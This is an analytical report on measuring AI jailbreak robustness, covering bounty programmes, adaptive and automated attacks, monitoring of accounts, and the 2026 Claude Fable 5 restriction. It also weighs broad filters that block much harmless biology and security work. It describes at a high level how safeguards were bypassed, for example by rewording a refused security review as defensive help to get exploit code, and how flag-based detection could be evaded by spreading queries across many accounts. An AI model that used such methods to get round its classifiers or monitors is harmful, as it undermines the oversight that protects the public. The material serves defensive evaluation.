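The time participants spent doesn't settle the ranking. The four universal attacks on the old system took an average of 27 hours by the participants' own estimates, and the only one on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the single finding against the final system took 30 hours. Anthropic points out that 30 hours is the longest minimum time for any system, but even if two systems are equally strong, the fastest of 13 attacks on one will usually be faster than the only attack on the other.

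A reward programme also tests a system only against the people who take part. Nobody in the programme found an attack that made the cascade answer every question in as much detail as the unprotected model. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Participants found no universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,736 hours of attacks, which shows that finding one was difficult for them, but one could still exist.

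### How much an attack weakens the model

An attack that gets past a classifier can make the generator less useful, because the generator has to deal with a convoluted prompt as well as the question. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two attacks that worked against the 2025 design, using harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The model therefore kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about 15% under the second.

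These losses matter most to a novice. Sharma and colleagues illustrated how errors build up with a simple model of a 50-step scientific process. They assumed that fully detailed help gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and that half the detail gives 50%. Their best red-teamer got full detail on six of ten questions, so they assumed full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then

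0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with the unprotected model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with the protected one. Real attackers would do better, because they can repeat a failed step, ask follow-up questions and check answers against other sources. Someone with relevant training may need help with only one or two steps, so errors would have little chance to accumulate.

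The gap between 49% and 32.3% shows that attackers can look for methods that do less damage. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) had found an even wider range in open models, where one attack reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91% and another had no effect. Larger models did not lose less accuracy in those experiments.

Newer models appear to lose less accuracy under attack. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 attacks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of harmless questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason, and even under attack it scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did under normal conditions. An attacker may therefore get better answers from a strong model under attack than from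 a weaker model with no safeguards.

Most of the 28 attacks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so a small average loss does not mean an attacker could use them. The exception, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded the deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. It reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting by only 2%. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the model's answers.

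The attacks may still reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, several of them reduced its performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe to release, unless they have measured the loss for the particular model, attack and task.

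## How adversarial tests are run and what their results mean

Anthropic's counts were hard to compare because the questions, rewards and query rules changed between campaigns. Tests by different developers vary even more. A claim that a system blocked 99% of attacks means little until the reader knows who attacked it and under what conditions.

| Condition | Tends to make a system look stronger | Tends to make it look weaker |
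|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A fixed set from earlier attacks | An attacker who adjusts to the system |
| Search | A small automated search | Experts with large automated searches |
| What the attacker can see | Only the final answer | Scores, weights or the filter's reasoning |
| Budget | A few hours or queries | Weeks, or hundreds of thousands of queries |
| Accounts | Bans for suspicious use | Exemption from bans |
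| Grading | Only accurate, detailed help counts | Any answer other than a refusal counts |
| Scope | One method must work on most requests | One harmful answer is enough |

### Why a fixed set of prompts misleads

The same model can score very well or very badly on static tests of the same subject. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, avoided unsafe answers to 94.3% of a set of severe biology prompts. When OpenAI tested it on another such set two months later, it refused only 10.3%. Neither test included the external classifiers. The results differed because attacker models had written the later prompts to get past GPT models.

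| Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Astra's high scores may overstate how well it would resist someone attacking it directly. OpenAI reduced one source of error by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. But neither attacker model could respond to Astra's answers in this test. A model can also score well just by refusing more. OpenAI notes that this may explain some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family.

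Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences failed on more than 90% of attempts, although the original tests had mostly found attack success rates near zero. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, found the same problem with filters. A set of filters that stopped one attack entirely failed against another in 71% of cases, even with thresholds strict enough to block 15% of harmless requests.

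A repaired system can block the attack that prompted the repair and still be vulnerable to others. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that let GPT-5.6 Sol solve 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak, but outside testers still found universal jailbreaks in every round of their own tests.

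### People, programs and access

Nasr and colleagues point out that skilled people still regularly break language models where automated methods have failed. A test that uses only human attackers or only automated methods can therefore miss weaknesses that the other would find.

Automated searches are also difficult to compare by size. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It reported 200,000 hours for Astra, but the smaller figure is not evidence of a weaker test. It covers only part of the search and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers find more with the same computing power.

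An attacker's access to the model matters as much as the effort put into the attack. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. At the middle level, the attacker can send inputs and see the scores the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output. Publishing a classifier's weights gives every attacker white-box access to it. When OpenAI released open classifiers in 2025, David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, told Fortune (2025) that this would help attackers as well as defenders.

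Outside testers often have grey-box access, an intermediate level. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, see the exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that checks answers, and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. Ordinary users can't see any of this. In earlier tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off some safeguards and account enforcement so testers could examine one part of the system at a time.

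Testers with extra access find weaknesses faster, so their success may overstate what an outsider could do in the same time. If they fail despite that access, their failure is stronger evidence of robustness than a failure by outsiders. Nasr and colleagues go further and assume, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. A developer estimating the risk from novices also needs to know how long an attack takes without these advantages.

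### What counts as a success

A model can agree to a harmful request and then give a useless answer. McKenzie and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if an automated judge gave the answer the highest harm rating. The judge compared the answer with the attacker's original question, so attackers could not succeed by getting a good answer to a harmless rewording of a dangerous question.

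Other tests measure what the attacker can accomplish. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt the cybersecurity tasks with the filters' blocking turned off. It solved 83.0% with the universal jailbreak in its prompt and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability to solve them. The drop to 10% with blocking on was therefore caused by the safeguards, not the jailbreak.

Results also depend on the subject of the requests and on how many of them one method must unlock, because a single harmful answer is easier to get than a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says public evidence is hard to follow partly because robustness varies so much between subjects, developers and kinds of access. A developer can truthfully report that its new model resisted attacks on biological misuse even as people on social media show it producing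 toxic text.

OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of exchanges. Whether it does depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an operation takes 100 exchanges and each attempt has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards. If one failure ends the operation, the chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker can retry failed exchanges, the operation takes about 105 attempts on average, and the effort grows only in proportion to the number of exchanges. Filters therefore help much more if repeated failures end the attacker's access.

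### From one attempt to a hundred

If an attacker succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A developer could accurately describe a system as blocking 99% of attacks even if an attacker who keeps trying is likely to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 0.01), the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

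Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending an identical prompt in a new conversation is close to an independent attempt, because the model picks its words partly at random. But some requests are much easier to get past the safeguards than others, attackers learn from their failures, and the developer may close the account. The table shows four invented cases in which the first attempt always has a 1% chance of success.

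| What happens after the first attempt | Chance of success within 20 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1% chance | 18% | 63% |
| The method always works on 1% of requests and never on the rest | 1% | 1% |
| The attacker learns, adding one percentage point per attempt | 90% | Certain |
| Each attempt has an independent 1% chance, but a ban follows the 20th | 18% | 18% |

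A success rate for one attempt is therefore compatible with almost any result over 100 attempts, and a rate over many attempts doesn't determine the rate for one. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured how often prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in outside material, could redirect an agent into harmful actions. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak because the user is usually the victim. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra figure could mean that every attempt in every scenario had about a 0.6% chance of success, or that attacks always worked in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others. More attempts would raise the success rate in the first case but not in the second.

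OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test counts one unsafe answer in *n* attempts as a failure. This measures risk better than the average success rate per attempt, but it also magnifies grading errors, because one safe answer wrongly graded as unsafe is enough to fail the model. OpenAI warns that scores vary more when attack budgets are large, and it described the GPT-5.6 results as "directional rather than definitive". GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors.

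### Watching accounts as well as messages

Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice an attack. The monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the high-risk activity in a difficult set of cybersecurity examples. If its misses were independent, someone who sent three such requests would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected all three times. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak could avoid detection, but finding one usually takes many failed attempts.

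In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated search that found universal jailbreaks of classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The search took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. Each run cost a few hundred dollars, which would deter almost no one. But such a search triggers a very large number of flags, a pattern the developer can detect even if the final jailbreak gets through.

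This signal can be strong. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of harmless messages and an ordinary user sends 1,000 messages a month, so that user gets one flag a month on average. If flags are independent, the chance of ten or more in a month is about one in nine million, so a rule that sends every account with ten flags in a month to a reviewer would rarely affect ordinary users. A search that makes 660,000 queries, half of them flagged, would reach ten flags after about 20 queries. To keep every account below ten flags, the attacker would need more than 36,000 accounts.

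AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across batches of traffic. Monitoring each account catches a search run from a single account, and comparing accounts can reveal a search split among many. AISI thinks it may be very difficult to defend against its search by improving the classifiers alone, because the search is a general procedure that can be rerun against the new version.

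AISI's test conditions left out much of this protection. The OpenAI accounts it used were exempt from bans, and AISI says that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have got it banned. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. AISI withheld some details, and both companies developed specific countermeasures before it published the announcement. The result shows that the classifiers were vulnerable to a sustained search, but not that an ordinary user could have completed such a search without being detected.

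OpenAI says it can respond to a suspicious account by monitoring it more closely, blocking more strictly, removing access to advanced biology or cybersecurity functions, or banning it. Businesses that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. For Astra, OpenAI also planned for attackers who combine individually permitted steps across several sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI's monitoring now covers more context for users it considers high-risk.

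Flags are not independent for harmless users either, because a security researcher or toxicologist may trigger the filter every day. A rule based on ten flags would soon catch them. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason and offers verified professionals separate access with more permissive limits. That reduces false alarms but makes a stolen professional account more valuable to an attacker.

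### How long experts need

AISI uses expert time as a rough measure of how hard a system is to break. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but this took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

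This is a large improvement, but it comes from only two systems. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier system, so the first figure is mostly the time AISI took to find and apply it. The later system required a new attack. If a known attack had worked on it too, its time could have been equally short, even with its other defences almost unchanged.

Progress also varies widely between systems and subjects. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours to jailbreak. Models with downloadable weights were much easier to attack, because a user can remove their refusal training and switch off any filters. Developers also cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

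The improvement came mostly from work on safeguards rather than from more capable models. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' scores on difficult science questions accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may even be easier to attack if it handles a language that its filter does not.

Later tests do not show the time needed to break safeguards continuing to rise, although they covered cybersecurity instead of biology. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about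 six hours. AISI often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's safeguards as well.

The time needed to break a system depends on the attackers as much as on the system. AISI's team has practised for years and builds on its earlier attacks, so a system that takes six hours to break, as its predecessor did, may still be stronger. The team also had unusual access to GPT-5.6, which probably shortened its work. Nobody can separate these effects from the strength of the system without a fixed group of attackers and fixed rules.

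### Outside tests of OpenAI's 2026 models

OpenAI describes two sets of outside jailbreak tests for GPT-5.6, which it released in July, and another for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

| Model and testers | Access | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, AISI | Policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and live classifier decisions | Several rounds, with jailbreaks often found within hours | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round |
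| GPT-5.6, four private organisations | The monitor's reasoning and live classifier decisions | More than a month | OpenAI fixed all findings before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations | Feedback on which stage of the safeguards blocked a request | Not published | No jailbreak that met the criteria |

AISI's result is the most worrying of the three. Some of its jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without reducing the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying partly on other barriers, including account enforcement and the difficulty of completing a real attack.

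Astra's result looks much better, but several things differed besides the model. A jailbreak qualified only if it got the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid without making it much less capable. Producing a few harmful answers would not have been enough. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it added protections against them.

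Without the number of hours spent testing, readers also can't infer as much from the clean result. If successes arrive at a steady average rate, the rule of three applies to hours as well as samples, so finding none in *T* hours rules out any rate above about 3/*T* per hour. The average time to a success could be as short as 10 hours if testers found none in 30 hours, but would have to be at least 1,000 hours if they found none in 3,000. Either estimate would apply only to those testers using the methods they tried.

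SecureBio tested Astra's biological safeguards with a set of harmful and harmless requests. Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio later found a failure on DNA screening in GPT-6.2 Astra that needed no jailbreak, so outside testing can be valuable even when nobody tries to trick the model.

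### Whether experts succeed, and what it costs them

Expert attackers usually still succeed. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and it found more in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Davies thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" when they face dedicated adversaries, because attackers improve whenever defences do. A safeguard that lasts seven hours offers little protection against a well-funded group of specialists.

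For the best-defended subjects, however, a successful attack now takes much more time and skill. Almost anyone could spend ten minutes using a public attack, but many people could not do seven hours of specialist work or spend months building an automated search. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own team. It also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay dangerous abilities from becoming easily and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare.

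The protection gained by making jailbreaks harder to find depends on whether attackers can share them. If a specialist spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and 100 people use it, that is about four minutes of work per person. A novice can copy it without the specialist's skill. If the developer blocks it after the first few uses, most of those people can't use it, and someone has to find another. OpenAI has a team on call at all hours to reproduce and block newly reported jailbreaks.

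## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: a deployed filter under attack

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because researchers had reported a jailbreak. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. After the restriction, Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for more than two weeks. Officials, Anthropic and outside security experts disagreed about whether the jailbreak had exposed anything dangerous.

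### A cautious release

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one).

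When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the June 9 launch) answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is not a false positive rate, because some of the flagged sessions may have involved real misuse, and one session can contain many harmless requests. According to SC Media, the system screened requests in two stages, much like the probe and classifier Anthropic had described in January.

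Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for a possible reward, and found none. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that such people would need at least 330 hours on average to find one. AISI made progress towards one despite having only a brief time to test. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that they could be detected before anyone used them widely.

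### The safety margin

Anthropic's filter blocks requests that look harmful or ambiguous, as well as many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might choose this. Suppose a request has a probability *q* of being harmful, a needless block costs *B*, and a missed attack costs *M*. Blocking the request does less expected damage when *q* · *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) · *B*, which is the same as

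q > B / (B + M)

If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much damage as a needless block, the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 999 in every 1,000 requests at that threshold are harmless.

Switching to the weaker model reduces *B*, which makes a wide margin easier to justify. If an answer from Opus 4.8 is only a fifth as bad for the user as no answer, the threshold in this example falls to about 0.02%. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argued that users should accept the frequent switches because their practical alternative was to use Opus all the time. This is persuasive for users whose requests rarely trigger the filter, but biologists gained much less from the new model because Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology requests.

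The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks. The table uses invented scores from 0 to 100 and a trick that lowers every score by 15 points.

| Request | Normal score | Score with the trick | Result if the threshold is 50 | Result if the threshold is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably harmless security work | 30 | 15 | Passes either way | Passes only with the trick |
| Ambiguous security work | 60 | 45 | Passes only with the trick | Blocked either way |
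| Clear help with an attack | 90 | 75 | Blocked either way | Blocked either way |

With the lower threshold, the trick works but unlocks only something that was probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it. Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do only a limited amount with them.

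The protection from a wide margin depends on how far a jailbreak can lower the classifier's score. The 2022 injury filter had an extremely strict threshold, but passages that clearly described deaths still got past it. A wide margin is little help when a classifier scores a dangerous request as clearly safe.

### Three days from release to shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. The officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then cited a national security threat, without giving details, and gave the company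 90 minutes to take the model down.

The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to restrict access, and President Donald Trump approved. At about 5:30 p.m. on Friday, the White House told Anthropic that export controls would apply to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

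Fortune (2026) explains that US export controls count giving a technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The order therefore covered many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### What the Amazon researchers had found

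Anthropic had already shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who created the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme. She described its contents in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, an essay on the website of her company, Luta Security. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers then asked for ordinary defensive help with the same code and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the fixes.

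Anthropic's description sounds more serious. The technique led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Both accounts could be accurate, because a programmer may have to check a repair by trying to exploit the flaw, and the same test can show an attacker how to exploit an unrepaired system.

Moussouris argued that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she thought Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. She also expected foreign and downloadable models, which the US cannot restrict in this way, to match Fable 5 within months. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the controls. Their appeal shows how widely the profession disliked the order, but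 they had not read the report. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks checking the findings against other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. An attacker who used the technique for these tasks would therefore have gained nothing they couldn't already get from other models. Because Opus 4.8 answered the requests that the filter blocked, an attacker might have got the same result even if the filter had worked as intended.

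This comparison is strong evidence about the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report but weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had used known or planted flaws. The technique could have been much more dangerous if it also worked on code with flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5.

### The government's case

CyberScoop reports that the officials worried that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a comparable threat, because none was as capable as Mythos. On this view, a bypass that is tolerable in a weaker model may be unacceptable in a stronger one, even if its first known use is harmless.

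Officials also could not know within a day whether a technique that worked on simple vulnerabilities would work on harder ones. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and would have avoided the order if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

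Besides Amazon's claimed jailbreak, CyberScoop mentions one that another cybersecurity researcher claimed within days of the release. Experts replied that nobody had shown they could get past the safeguards and reach the new abilities that worried officials. On June 30, Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one. A jailbreak can be real and still minor if it produces an answer that the filter should have blocked but that falls within the safety margin. To decide whether a jailbreak matters, outsiders would need to know what the model produced and how much it would help an attacker.

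### Whether anyone can require full robustness

Axios reports that officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the model, and that the source close to the government complained that Anthropic had not fixed the reported bypass. Neither is a demand that a model resist every jailbreak. The reasoning CyberScoop reports comes closer to that demand, because if any success by American researchers means that adversaries could succeed too, only a model without jailbreaks would be safe to release.

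No developer has shown that it can meet such a standard. Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and by the end of 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Moussouris objected separately that some requests are useful to attackers precisely because they are useful to defenders. If an attacker and a defender sent the same request about the same code, no classifier could distinguish them by the text alone.

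A government could still decide that a model too dangerous to release with imperfect safeguards should not be public at all, and the impossibility of full robustness might support that decision. The argument against it in this case is that the reported bypass did not give anyone access to the model's most dangerous abilities, while the shutdown took a useful tool away from defenders.

The government accepted less than full robustness when it lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The company still said it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

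### A repair for one technique

Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When an attempt gets through, the model may provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure is weak evidence about other techniques, because Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to catch this one. The gains of the 2022 injury filter had the same limit. An attacker will also choose whichever technique works best. If a filter blocks one technique 99% of the time and another 60% of the time, an attacker who knows both will use the second and succeed on 40% of attempts, about twice the average rate for the two techniques.

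The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, provides better evidence about the whole system. Its researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The department had imposed the controls, so it had an obvious reason to look for remaining problems. But this is Anthropic's summary of the result, and it omits how long the researchers spent attacking the safeguards and how often they succeeded.

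Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the increase in false positives supports her second prediction.

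### Which security requests to block

After the return, Anthropic published a more detailed description of what its cybersecurity classifiers should catch.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
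| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow |

The two dual-use categories are hard to tell apart. A request to check code for flaws reads the same whether the flaws are obvious or so subtle that only Fable 5 could find them. A classifier that also processes the answer has more information, but it still has to estimate whether a different model could have found the same flaw. The correct classification can also change when another company releases a better model.

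### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the June dispute on the lack of a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Software vulnerabilities already have such a system, called CVSS, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses whether jailbreaks need an equivalent. Anthropic has drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

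| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools can do the same | Output at expert level, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
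| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores determines one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores is reasonable on such a scale because, as with logarithms, adding points corresponds to multiplying the risk. If each extra point meant three times the risk, two would mean nine times the risk.

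Simply adding the scores would overrate a jailbreak that is broad, easy and public but gives attackers nothing new. If capability gain is zero, the draft therefore stops the scoring and assigns CJS-0. In all other cases, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for instance, nobody can repair the weakness soon or an attacker could combine it with other known weaknesses.

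Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find it that month, when the example assumes no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. A technique that found only this flaw would score zero for breadth, but the draft lets assessors raise the final level for a single critical discovery in widely deployed software.

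A jailbreak that got the same output from a model today would be rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known the technique was. Log4Shell is now public and every scanner detects it, so the output would provide no capability gain. The rating changes only because defenders and attackers now have better tools.

The same reasoning applies to the Amazon report. If Anthropic is right that other available models could do everything in it, the technique added no capability and its reported use would be rated CJS-0. Anyone who suspected that the technique also worked on harder code would have to test that before giving it a higher rating. The scale would not have settled the argument in June, but it would have made clear that this test could.

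Measuring a jailbreak's capability gain against other models can understate the risk. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models and attackers can jailbreak both. Each company could cite the other's model as an available tool and score its own jailbreak's capability gain as zero, even though the two models together have made attacks easier. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "widely available" tools, so the score would depend largely on whether a model that attackers must jailbreak to use counts as widely available.

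0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, gives weaknesses shared by several companies almost the opposite weight from Anthropic's scale. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10, based 40% on breadth across companies and models, 30% on flexibility across subjects, and 30% on the danger of the output. A jailbreak that worked on every model would score at least 4 even if its output was useless. This score suits ranking techniques by how many developers need to fix them, whereas Anthropic's scale is better for deciding how urgently one developer needs to act.

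Anthropic used the scale's terms when it reported finding no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, the version it released in September. This is a weaker claim than saying that nobody found a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak could work on many tasks and still get a lower rating for being hard to discover or use. It also doesn't rule out high-severity jailbreaks.

### Narrower filters from August to November

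Anthropic began reducing the biology blocks first. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had launched with a very broad classifier because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Over the summer, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model.

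The update mainly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and health workers doing clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research. It illustrated the difficulty with the blood-pressure drug captopril, whose developers had to isolate toxic components of snake venom.

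In September, Fable 5.1 brought a similar change for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The government had restricted Fable 5 three months earlier over a technique that mostly found vulnerabilities.

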